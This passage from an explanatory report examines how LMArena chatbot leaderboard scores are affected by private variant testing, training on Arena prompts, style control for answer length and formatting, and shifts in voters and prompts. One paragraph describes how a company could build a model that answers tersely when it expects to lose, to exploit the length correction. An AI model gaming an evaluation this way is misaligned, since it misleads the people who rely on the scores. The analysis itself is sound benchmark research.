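| Variants | Votes each | Real spread (*d*) | Expected gain | Real part | Error part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,000 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 27 | 3,000 | 5 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 15 | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| 27 | 3,000 | 15 | 33 | 28 | 5 |
| 27 | 1,000 | 15 | 37 | 24 | 13 |
| 27 | 3,000 | 40 | 81 | 79 | 2 |

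LMArena simulated the case in the first row and got 11 points, close to the 14 in the table. Ties, which the formula leaves out, would explain part of the difference. The appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 18 points for the same case because its approximation for *c* is too high for so few variants. LMArena's and the paper's estimates for identical variants therefore differ by only seven points. The larger numbers appear when the variants really differ, and nearly all of the gain in those cases is real.

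More votes reduce only the error. If Arena pools the votes from before and after release, the error shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. In the example with 27 variants, 2,000 fresh votes added to the original 3,000 would reduce it from 5 points to 3, and 27,000 would reduce it to half a point. The other 28 points would stay however many people voted, because visitors really do prefer the released model to the average variant by that much. The appendix calls this remainder a selection bias that does not vanish, but it does not make the published score wrong for the released model.

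Visitors may prefer the winner for reasons other than capability. Selection favors whatever makes them vote for an answer, and variants of one model may differ more in tone and layout than in capability. The winner in the example is about 1.8 standard deviations above the family average in true Arena strength. If Arena strength and coding ability had a correlation of 0.3 among the variants, the winner would be only about 0.55 standard deviations above average at coding. With no correlation, it would be no better at coding than a variant picked at random. LMArena's statement that any substantial gain must come from a better model is therefore true only if "better" means that Arena's visitors prefer it.

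Private testing also affects comparisons over time. If a company goes from testing one variant to testing 27, its next model's score rises by about 33 points under these assumptions, even if the company's methods have not improved. If it tests 27 variants again for the following model, both scores include the same advantage, so the difference between them is unaffected. Doubling the number to 54 would add only about five points.

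The calculation assumes a fixed set of variants. A company that studies the first results, adjusts its model and tests again can raise its score further, because each round starts from the best variant from the last. It would also be learning from Arena's data, which was the critics' other complaint.

### What Arena's data is worth to a company

Each battle sends the visitor's prompt to two models, so a company that runs its own models can see every prompt they receive. At the time of the dispute, a developer whose model ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Private variants bring in more prompts. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

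*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On single days, Google and OpenAI each had a model in as many as 34% of the battles the script recorded, against at most 3.3% for the small company Reka. These peaks are rough because they come from 100 to 200 battles a day. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also said that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles and accused the critics of reporting 8.8%. Much of this disagreement was about definitions, because the critics counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding the open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%.

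The prompts are useful for training because some of them recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To see how much a company could gain, the researchers trained three versions of a Cohere base model with seven billion parameters. Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the three training mixtures. The rest of each mixture came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks, and the training was otherwise the same.

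They tested the three versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts the Arena team had selected from visitors' submissions. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and picked the better one. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
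| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the "112%" improvement in the paper's abstract. The MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge instead of human votes, so its results are not evidence of gains on Arena itself.

The objection is valid for the size of the gain. On Arena's scale, raising a win rate against one opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% would be a gain of about 200 points, and nobody has shown that human voters would reward this training so heavily. The critics had already pointed out that ArenaHard's rankings have a correlation of 98.6% with Arena's. But that figure comes from models trained in the usual way, and it may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompts as the test. The experiment does show that after training on Arena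 data, a model gives answers to Arena-style prompts that GPT-4o prefers more often.

The MMLU result is weaker evidence that the training taught nothing else. MMLU mostly tests knowledge that a model picks up before this stage of training, so the score was unlikely to move much. A comparison on conversations from another source would have better tested whether the gain was specific to Arena.

### Llama 4 Maverick

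Meta's release of Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 turned the question into a public controversy. When Meta announced its Maverick model, it cited an Arena score of 1,417, which put the model in second place. But that score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. When LMArena later added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, it scored about 1,270 and came 32nd.

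A gap of nearly 150 points means that visitors would prefer the experimental version about 70% of the time. Sampling error can't explain this, since the gap between two models with 3,000 votes each has a standard error of only nine points. Choosing the best of 27 similar variants is also an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a gain this large only if the standard deviation among the variants were more than 70 points. Meta's deliberate tuning for conversation is a better explanation, and the company would have learned from private testing how well the tuning worked.

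The score of 1417 may well have accurately measured the experimental version that visitors saw. It was wrong for the model that Meta released, and more votes on the experimental version would not have corrected that. The case also shows how much preference and capability can differ, because the two versions shared a name and a model family.

### Copies in public and variants in private

A company can benefit from luck without keeping anything secret. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a company publicly enters several copies, or near-copies, of one model. They assumed that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the most favourable case for Arena's method.

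Each copy receives its own votes and therefore has its own chance of a lucky score, which Hays and colleagues call the lottery-ticket effect. A copy also gives every other model a new opponent. This can help or hurt the company, but the researchers proved that the effect is small when each pair of models has many votes. A copy therefore helps when the model has a real but uncertain chance of first place. In simulations matched to Arena data, some models improved their rank substantially with one or a few copies. Scores near the top of the list are close enough for copies to help. When the paper was written, the leading model had an expected win rate of only 58% against the model in 20th place, a gap of about 56 points.

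Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each company ranks its own models, and if this order doesn't match the vote-based scores, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose Cohere had entered its two identical copies under this rule and ranked copy A above copy B. If A scored 1069 and B 1052, both would keep their scores. If A scored 1052 and B 1069, both would receive 1052. In either case, Cohere's best score is A's score, just as if it had entered A alone. The rule works only if companies must commit to their order before they see the votes, and it doesn't cover private variants that a company withdraws before the public ranking.

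Outsiders do not know how many hidden variants a company tested. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many it could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of 394 leads over the next model were too small to be convincing even if the company had tested only one variant. Of the other three, one stopped being convincing if the company had tested three variants. The top model's lead stayed convincing with up to 13 to 17 variants, depending on how alike they were.

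Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so when they all take the same test, their sampling errors are similar and picking the best score gains less. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants required the same caution as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. Similarity limits the gain much less on Arena, where each variant meets different visitors with different prompts. Even identical copies have almost independent sampling errors there, as Cohere's test with the smaller model illustrated.

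Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboard operators ask companies how many candidates they tested and request a record showing that they fixed the set before any feedback arrived. Their method does not cover variants that a company develops in response to earlier results. This exception matters for Arena, which shares conversations from private tests with companies to help them improve their models.

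### The rules now in force

Arena now states on its policy page that companies may test several variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints". A private variant stays on the site under its own code name until it has at least 1,000 votes and its score has settled, or until the company withdraws it. Arena then removes the variant and sends the results only to the company. Once the test of a publicly released model begins, neither the company nor Arena can stop it, and Arena will publish the score.

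When a company releases a privately tested model, Arena labels its score preliminary until enough new votes have come in. In its 2025 reply, LMArena had planned to apply a "provisional" label only if more than ten models had been tested in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 fresh votes. The current label applies regardless of the number of variants, but the policy no longer specifies how many fresh votes are enough. That number matters most when the private test was short. With 27 variants, 1,000 votes each and a real spread of 15 points, the winner's score starts out about 13 points too high. If Arena keeps the old votes, it needs about 3,300 fresh ones to reduce the error to three points.

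A company can also put a model on the leaderboard before its official release if visitors can already use it by name in Arena's direct chat. The company must publicly promise to make the model generally available within two weeks of the score's publication and confirm in writing that it will release the same model that was tested. It must then keep the model available for at least 30 days, a minimum that also applies to ordinary launches through a company's own service. If the company misses the deadline, cuts off access early or releases a different model, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again. Under these rules, the experimental Maverick could not have kept its place once it was known to differ from the released model.

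*The Leaderboard Illusion* had also recommended publishing every private variant's score and limiting the number of variants, for example to three at a time. The policy includes neither change. Readers can tell from a preliminary label that a company tested the model before release, but not whether the score is from its only variant or the best of 27.

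## How much of a score is length, formatting and tone?

Private testing favours whatever visitors like, and they tend to like long, heavily formatted answers. In August 2024 the organisers began publishing a second ranking that uses a method they call style control to try to remove this preference from the scores. Style control can move a model by ten places or more, but it can't show whether the preference is a bias, because longer answers often contain more of what the visitor asked for.

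### How the correction works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the post that introduced the method, lists four features of an answer: its length in tokens (words or parts of words) and its numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. The last three are elements of Markdown, the simple markup most chatbots write in. For each feature, LMSYS takes the relative difference between the two answers in a battle:

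relative difference = (count for A − count for B) / (count for A + count for B)

The result lies between −1 and 1. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens have a relative difference of 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 0.33, although both pairs are 20 tokens apart. LMSYS then standardises each feature, so that its values across all battles have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Call the standardised values *z*. They enter the Bradley-Terry formula as extra terms:

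log-odds that A wins = *a* − *b* + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄

As before, *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models. The four coefficients γ are the same for every model and prompt, and minimising the same total penalty gives both the coefficients and the strengths. The strengths from this fit, converted to points in the usual way, are the style-controlled scores. They estimate how visitors would vote if the two answers had the same length and formatting.

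The fit can estimate the effect of length because each model's answers vary in length. Suppose model A usually writes longer answers than model B. If A wins more often when its answer is unusually long compared with B's, length gets a positive coefficient. If A's answers were always twice as long as B's, we couldn't tell from their battles alone how much of A's advantage came from length.

In August 2024 the coefficient for length was 0.249, so a difference of one standard deviation in length was worth about 43 points (0.249 × 174). Suppose two equally strong models answer the same prompt with equal formatting, but A writes 600 tokens and B writes 300. The relative difference in length is 300/900, or 0.33. LMSYS's post doesn't give the standard deviation of this feature, but if it was 0.3, then *z* is 1.11 and length adds 0.277 to A's log-odds. This is equivalent to a 48-point lead and raises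 A's expected win rate from 50% to 57%. The advantage would be 72 points if the standard deviation was 0.2, and 36 points if it was 0.4.

Style control adjusts a model's score according to how its answers differ in style from its opponents', on average. If its answers are half a standard deviation longer, the score drops by about 22 points. A model that writes long answers only when its opponents do loses almost no points.

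### What LMSYS found in August 2024

The post set out to explain two puzzles. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked among the best models on the site, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS fitted the votes with all four features and again with only some of them:

| Feature | Coefficient, all four features | Points per standard deviation | Coefficient without length |
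|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| List items | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

The formatting coefficients are two to four times as large when the fit leaves out length. Long answers tend to have more lists, headers and bold text, so without length in the fit, those coefficients include some of its effect.

The ranks of several well-known models changed a good deal. These ranks allow ties, so several models could share sixth place.

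| Model | Plain rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest stayed in first place. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to share first place with it, and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its own tables show no change overall and a rise of one place on hard prompts.

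LMSYS called length the dominant factor, and it did have the largest effect per standard deviation, but formatting mattered more for some models. Claude 3 Opus gained two places when LMSYS controlled only for length and eight when it controlled only for formatting, probably because it used less formatting than its rivals. Even a feature with a small coefficient can change a model's rank a lot if the model is unusual enough on that feature.

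### How far rankings differ now

Style control was optional at first, but it has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025 (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *RSI Arena*). The switch changed the headline scores that month, even though the models had not changed.

Style control had a modest effect near the top of Arena's own list in summer 2025. Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automated copy of Arena's table from 25 June 2025, lists the same two Google models in first and second place with and without style control. Of the four models that shared third place without it, one from OpenAI moved up to share second, another stayed third, one from DeepSeek fell to sixth and one from xAI fell to seventh.

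The effect is much larger on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government that also applies style control by default. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, recorded some of its live ranks on 27 July 2026:

| Model | Plain rank | Style-controlled rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
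| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

The controlled ranking is more believable to anyone who expects GPT-5.3 to beat Mistral Medium. The researchers point out that this expectation comes from other evaluations, so it isn't an independent check. The controlled ranking also leaves the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite well above the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When many models have similar scores, a small change in score can cause a large change in rank. In a separate analysis of 137,113 French battles, Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for formatting but not length. With this control, Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th place out of 116, yet the scores with and without the control had a correlation of 0.985. The higher-scoring model differed between the two sets of scores in only 5.3% of battles.

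*RSI Arena* covers models that differ greatly in style. In autumn 2026, ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same NVIDIA base model, and people compared the assistants in blind battles modelled on Arena's. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Controlling for style narrowed the range of the ten models' scores from 365 points to 208.

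In the same project, after a second round of training, NVIDIA's own assistant led the model trained by GPT-6 Astra by 93 points without style control, but the two were level with it. In a short extra round, which included some battles with web search, NVIDIA's model won 39 of its 65 battles against the Astra-trained model and lost 18. A person choosing between the two would therefore probably have preferred NVIDIA's. The controlled scores compare the models as if their answers had equal length and formatting, which was not true of the answers voters saw.

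### Emoji and tone

By early 2025, newer models on the site had become more cheerful. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025, added the number of emoji and the tone of the answers to the fit. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive".

Tone had a measurable effect, but a much smaller one than length. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. Each corresponds to a difference of between 3 and 7 points per standard deviation, while length still accounted for 41 points. The coefficient for emoji was −0.004, or less than one point, so visitors did not seem to reward emoji once the fit controlled for the other features. Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the new ranking, and Claude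 3.7 rose.

LMArena also published win rates by tone, without adjusting for which models wrote the answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65%. If visitors simply preferred warmer answers, very negative answers should have done worst.

The examples in the post suggest one reason. The "negative" example is a slightly pedantic, wrong answer to a riddle about how many sisters Sally has. The "very negative" example answers a nonsense question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge by correctly saying that this never happened. Two examples prove little, but they show how a tone label can also reflect correctness. A model that corrects a false premise may sound harsh, and visitors may vote for it because it is right.

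LMArena planned to add this control to all leaderboard categories. In October 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues modelled their own correction on Arena's, but they used only the four original features and left out emoji and tone.

### Do other sites find the same preferences?

Research on automatic judges had already raised the problem of length. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model, rather than a person, compares answers to 805 fixed instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be as detailed as possible. The researchers then fitted a regression with a term for length and set that term to zero to predict the win rates for answers of equal length, which were 41.9% and 51.6%.

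LMSYS's method for Arena used the same idea. The length correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's ranking had no style control at the time, and its visitors liked long answers too. So the better agreement suggests that the automatic judge had favoured length more than people did, though it doesn't show that people favoured length too much.

The data-labelling company Scale AI found that users of its chat application, who compare models during ordinary conversations, strongly preferred longer answers. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties or rejections of both answers. Scale AI's statistical model controls for length, Markdown and loading time. With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell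 from first to fourth in the ranking and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but also that a factor missing from its statistical model could be responsible. Reasoning could be that factor, since models that reason before answering are slower, and Scale found that reasoning helped on its harder prompts. Controlling for loading time may therefore remove some of the benefit of reasoning from a model's score. With this control alone, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh.

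The sizes of the preferences vary between sites. The next table compares coefficients from four fits that all use standardised relative differences.

| Feature | Arena, August 2024 | Arena, April 2025 | *RSI Arena*, first round | *RSI Arena*, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
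| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Arena's two sets of estimates agree closely, even though the later fit included extra features. *RSI Arena*'s estimates are based on about 800 votes in one round and 1,100 in the other, so much of the change between rounds could be chance. But its 95% intervals for lists are entirely above Arena's values in both rounds. Lists seem to have had a larger effect on votes in that experiment, which had its own models and voters, than on Arena.

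The preferences also depend on the task. In the French data, bold text was associated with higher odds of winning for advice, summaries and code, but not for translation, where there is little reason to emphasise anything. Code blocks raised the odds by 13% per standard deviation for programming questions and lowered them by 6% for writing tasks. A single coefficient for all prompts averages over these differences, so it corrects too much in some battles and too little in others.

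Arena's Search leaderboard ranks models that look things up on the web. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat, and it returned the leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry fit while it investigated. Answers built on search results contain links and citations, which the four style features do not count. Huang, Wang and colleagues followed Arena's example and left web-search battles out of their ratings.

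### What style control removes, and what it misses

A short answer may lose because it leaves out a step or because the model refused to help, and a long one may win because it explains its reasoning. In these cases length and quality are correlated, so the fit attributes part of quality's effect to length. LMSYS acknowledged this in its first post, giving step-by-step reasoning as an example of something that could make an answer both longer and better.

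*JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how people judge the quality of AI output, compared outputs that were deliberately made to differ in quality. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. A regression on length in data like these could attribute nearly all of the real difference in quality to length.

But a longer answer can also win votes without being better in the ways that matter most. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to medical cases were systematically longer, even where they were no better on points that affect patient safety.

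Two models in *RSI Arena* give a rough test of the correction, because their agents retrained them after seeing how people had voted:

- The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a median answer of only 61 tokens in the first round and came last, 207 points behind NVIDIA's assistant with style control. In the second round its median was 508 tokens and the gap was 35 points.
- The Astra-trained model went the other way, from 519 tokens to 305. Its deficit to NVIDIA's assistant grew from 21 points to 93 without style control, but the two models stayed level with it.

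The second case is to be expected if the shorter answers lost little substance and the correction worked. In the first case, if the answers had only become longer, the model should have gained much less under style control. The most likely explanation is that the 61-token answers left out things people wanted, so the longer ones really were better. The agent may also have improved other things, and the correction may be too weak for such extreme differences in length.

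Agreement with other tests doesn't answer the question either. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French rankings with seven capability benchmarks. Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, but each difference could be due to chance.

Any aspect of style that isn't on the list stays in the score. The French study added length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary to its fit. Vocabulary, measured as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, was one of the strongest factors. One standard deviation more variety went with 16.8% higher odds of winning, or about 27 points, compared with 18 for bold text and 14 for length. These figures use plain differences instead of relative ones, so they can't be compared with Arena's coefficients. With all the factors in the fit, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places from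 their plain rank.

It is hard to decide which features of an answer to list as style. A varied vocabulary, for example, could be a matter of style, or it could mean that the answer contains more specific information. Politeness, humour and confidence raise the same problem, and the votes can't be used to determine where the list should end.

A correction can also create new ways to raise a score. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers to the AlpacaEval instructions and cut most of them to a few characters, keeping intact those that were clearly good and about as long as the baseline's. The plain win rate was 3.7%, but the first version of the length correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression treated the losses as an effect of length. Adding a penalty to keep the length term small lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

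Arena is less exposed because all its models share one length coefficient, and a single company has little influence on it. A company still has some incentive to make its model answer very briefly when it is likely to lose. Suppose the model writes 10 tokens in such a battle and its opponent writes 500. With the 2024 coefficient and a standard deviation of 0.3, this counts as a handicap of about 140 points. If the two models are equally strong, the short answer's predicted chance of winning is only 31%, so a loss lowers the model's adjusted score less than an ordinary loss would. To exploit this, a company would need a model that can tell when it is about to lose, and wrong guesses would lower the model's plain score.

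### Why the votes alone can't settle it

The difficulty is that nobody assigns lengths to answers at random. A model writes more on some prompts than on others for reasons that may also affect how good the answer is. In simplified form, the fit estimates

length coefficient ≈ τ + κ × ρ

τ is the effect of one standard deviation of extra length when the content stays the same, κ is the effect of one standard deviation of better content, and ρ is the correlation between the differences in length and in content, after allowing for which models are competing. Only the total, τ + κρ, can be estimated from the votes. A coefficient of 0.25 could mean that length has an effect of 0.25 and is uncorrelated with content, or that length has an effect of 0.05, content has an effect of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.4.

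Which of these readings is correct determines whether style control adjusts a model's score by the right amount. In the earlier example, a model whose answers are half a standard deviation longer than its opponents' loses about 22 points. If all of those points come from length, the deduction is right. Under the other reading, only about 4 come from length and the remaining 17 or so come from better content, so style control deducts too much. A terse model would also get credit for content it never wrote. If models instead ramble when they don't know the answer, ρ is negative and style control deducts too little.

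More votes make the estimate of a model's total score more precise but don't help separate the effect of style from that of content. Comparing each model with itself helps only in part. In the French data, one standard deviation more bold text went with 29% higher odds of winning, but this fell to 11% once the fit accounted for which models had written the answers. Much of the raw pattern therefore came from differences between models. The remaining 11% could still reflect prompts on which a model both formats more and answers better.

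In battles inserted into ordinary chats, Arena corrects for two biases, one of which is a preference for the answer on the left. The site draws the two models at random, so the better answer is equally likely to be on either side, and any steady advantage for the left must come from its position. The correction uses the same arithmetic as the one for length, but the position coefficient, unlike the length coefficient, measures a causal effect.

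A similar experiment on formatting would be fairly simple. After both models have answered, the site would pick one of the two answers at random and show it without its bold text, headers and list marks, keeping every word. If formatting had no effect on votes, the formatted answers would win half of the decisive votes. About 9,500 decisive votes would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of ten rating points, and Arena collects far more than that. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed.

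Length is harder to test because it is difficult to lengthen an answer without adding content. Randomly asking a model for concise or detailed answers, as in the AlpacaEval experiment, measures the effect of the request, including whatever the model adds or leaves out. *JudgmentBench* tried to avoid this problem by reversing the usual pattern. It compared new, long outputs with the excellent ones from the original study, using 300 judgments from 12 people who had taken part before, but concluded that its analysis could not separate a bias towards length from real quality. A cleaner trial would pad answers with restatements and have someone check that the padding added no new facts.

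Even a perfect trial would measure only how much a feature affects votes, and someone would still have to decide whether to subtract that effect from the score. Headings that help a reader find the right step in a set of instructions, for example, are arguably part of a good answer.

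## Do the voters and their prompts stay the same?

Visitors to Arena became much more willing to reject both answers between 2023 and 2024, and by early 2025 they wrote far more of their prompts in languages other than English. Scores from different years may therefore not measure the same preference. The stricter standards hardly changed which model won in 2024, but a change in the prompts can alter the order of the models, especially if some models are no longer on the site.

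### Same models, harsher votes

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs drawn from 106 frozen models. Because the models didn't change, any change in the votes on a pair must come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

The researchers describe a vote with a simple threshold model. The voter sees answers of quality *q*_A and *q*_B and has a threshold *r*, the lowest quality he or she will accept. The vote is "both are bad" if

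max(*q*_A, *q*_B) < *r*

Suppose A's answer has a quality of 6 and B's has a quality of 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks A, while a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both. A higher threshold therefore turns votes for one answer into rejections of both, without changing anyone's view of which answer is better. Closer reading has the same effect, because a voter who notices more flaws rates both answers lower.

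The threshold model doesn't guarantee that the stronger model keeps its share of the remaining decisive votes. If the lost votes were mainly upsets, its share would rise. Chen and colleagues therefore measured this share separately, comparing each pair only with itself over time:

| Outcome | Average | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
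| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

Fourteen model pairs had at least 50 votes in mid-2023 and at least 50 in 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes can't have changed by more than about two percentage points, while rejections rose by about 14 points. The evidence for 2023 is weaker. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months and then stayed 4 to 6 points below its starting level. Comparisons with the leaderboard's first months are less reliable because few people were voting then, and on a small set of early models.

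Across the whole site, better models roughly offset the harsher standards. A typical model from August 2024 had an expected win rate of 78% against one from May 2023, yet "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. The share of these votes therefore didn't reflect the models' progress.

### Did the voters change, or something else?

Chen and colleagues first looked for explanations of the rise in rejections other than the voters. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month, and on easy English prompts it was 1.30. Rejections rose by 1.41 points a month for dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots and by 1.16 for models whose answers kept the same length, which makes an unannounced change in hosting less likely. The Arena team changed the battle page 56 times in this period,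 but rejections still rose by 1.03 points a month between changes.

Rejections by individual voters rose by 1.90 points a month among the 24,508 voters seen over at least a month. For the same voter on the same pair of models, the rise was 2.30 points, though this figure comes from only 11,642 votes. A change in who visits the site can't explain these increases, because they compare each voter with themselves.

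People who joined later were also harsher from the start. Among first recorded votes on the same pair, the share of "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points for each month later that a voter arrived. These voters had no earlier recorded votes on Arena, so they probably brought their higher standards with them. Seeing a strong model in one battle did not make voters harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise slowly with experience.

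The log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" can be several people in an office. It also contains no prompt text, only labels such as language and difficulty, and people may have asked harder questions in ways the labels miss. To explain the whole rise in standards, such unrecorded features would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones under a common statistical assumption, or 2.7 times as much under a looser one. The study also can't show that better models caused the rise, because model quality increased almost in a straight line with time, as did much else.

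Each pair's history is also short. The typical vote came from a pair that was on the site for about two months, and voters cast 92% of all votes in the dataset between January 2024 and August 2024, when the data end.

### Correcting the drift with frozen models

A frozen model can serve as a reference for the voters' standards. If rejections rise by five points on frozen pairs without model A and by six on pairs with it, only one of the six points is specific to A. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 18 frozen models with enough votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs without it and subtracted that from the model's own results. Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. The correction reduced the average to 0.19.

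Without a correction, a site that asked visitors whether each answer was acceptable would have reported that nearly all these unchanged models were getting worse. Direct comparisons gave stable results, which is a good reason to build scores on them, as Arena does.

But a score that counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, as Chen and colleagues' ratings do, still shifts a little when fewer votes are decisive. Suppose voters who choose an answer prefer A to B two to one. If 70% of votes are decisive, A leads by 83 points. If that share falls to 56%, a drop about as large as the one in 2024, A leads by 66 points. If only decisive votes are counted, A leads by 120 points in both cases.

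### What people ask

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the clearest figures on language. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian grew from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. After August 2024 the figures come only from battles with Cohere's models, which are a much smaller sample. Random pairing should still have given those models a normal mix of prompts.

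The paper also cites an Arena analysis that found a steady increase in mathematics, coding and longer conversations. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 battles from April to July 2025 by topic and found that about 30% concerned programming and software. The score therefore gives a lot of weight to what developers want.

Many prompts are repeats. In about 197,000 single-prompt conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, duplicates made up 20% on average and 26.5% in March. If near-identical wording counts as a repeat, 9% of December's prompts appeared again in January. Jung and colleagues found 205 prompts asking how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry" and more than 1,000 that were only a greeting. Visitors still picked a winner in 79% of the greeting battles.

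Repeated prompts keep part of the test the same from month to month, which helps with comparisons over time. But we learn less about a model from 205 votes on one spelling question than from 205 votes on different questions.

Votes on the same question can measure something different as models improve. Jung and colleagues used two language models to check the answers to 2,143 mathematics problems. Where one answer was right and the other wrong, visitors picked the right one 74% of the time. Both answers were right in 67% of the battles, and visitors still chose a winner in 56% of these. As more models solve the typical problem, votes on mathematics will depend less on which model is right and more on how each explains its answer.

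### How a new mix of prompts moves scores

Suppose model A leads model B by 40 points on English prompts and trails by 20 on all others. If *w* is the share of prompts in other languages, A's overall lead is approximately

(1 − *w*) × 40 − *w* × 20

A leads by about 26 points with the April 2023 share of 23.9% and by about 14 with the January 2025 share of 43.5%. Its lead shrinks by 12 points although neither model has changed. If A had led by 40 points in every language, the new mix would not have changed its lead.

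The rankings of real models do vary by topic. Jung and colleagues ranked models separately within 53 topics. The applied engineering ranking had a correlation of more than 0.93 with the overall ranking, but the data processing ranking had a correlation of only 0.60. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Chance lowers such correlations when a topic has few votes, but it can't explain the record of MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model that came 19th overall and first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses.

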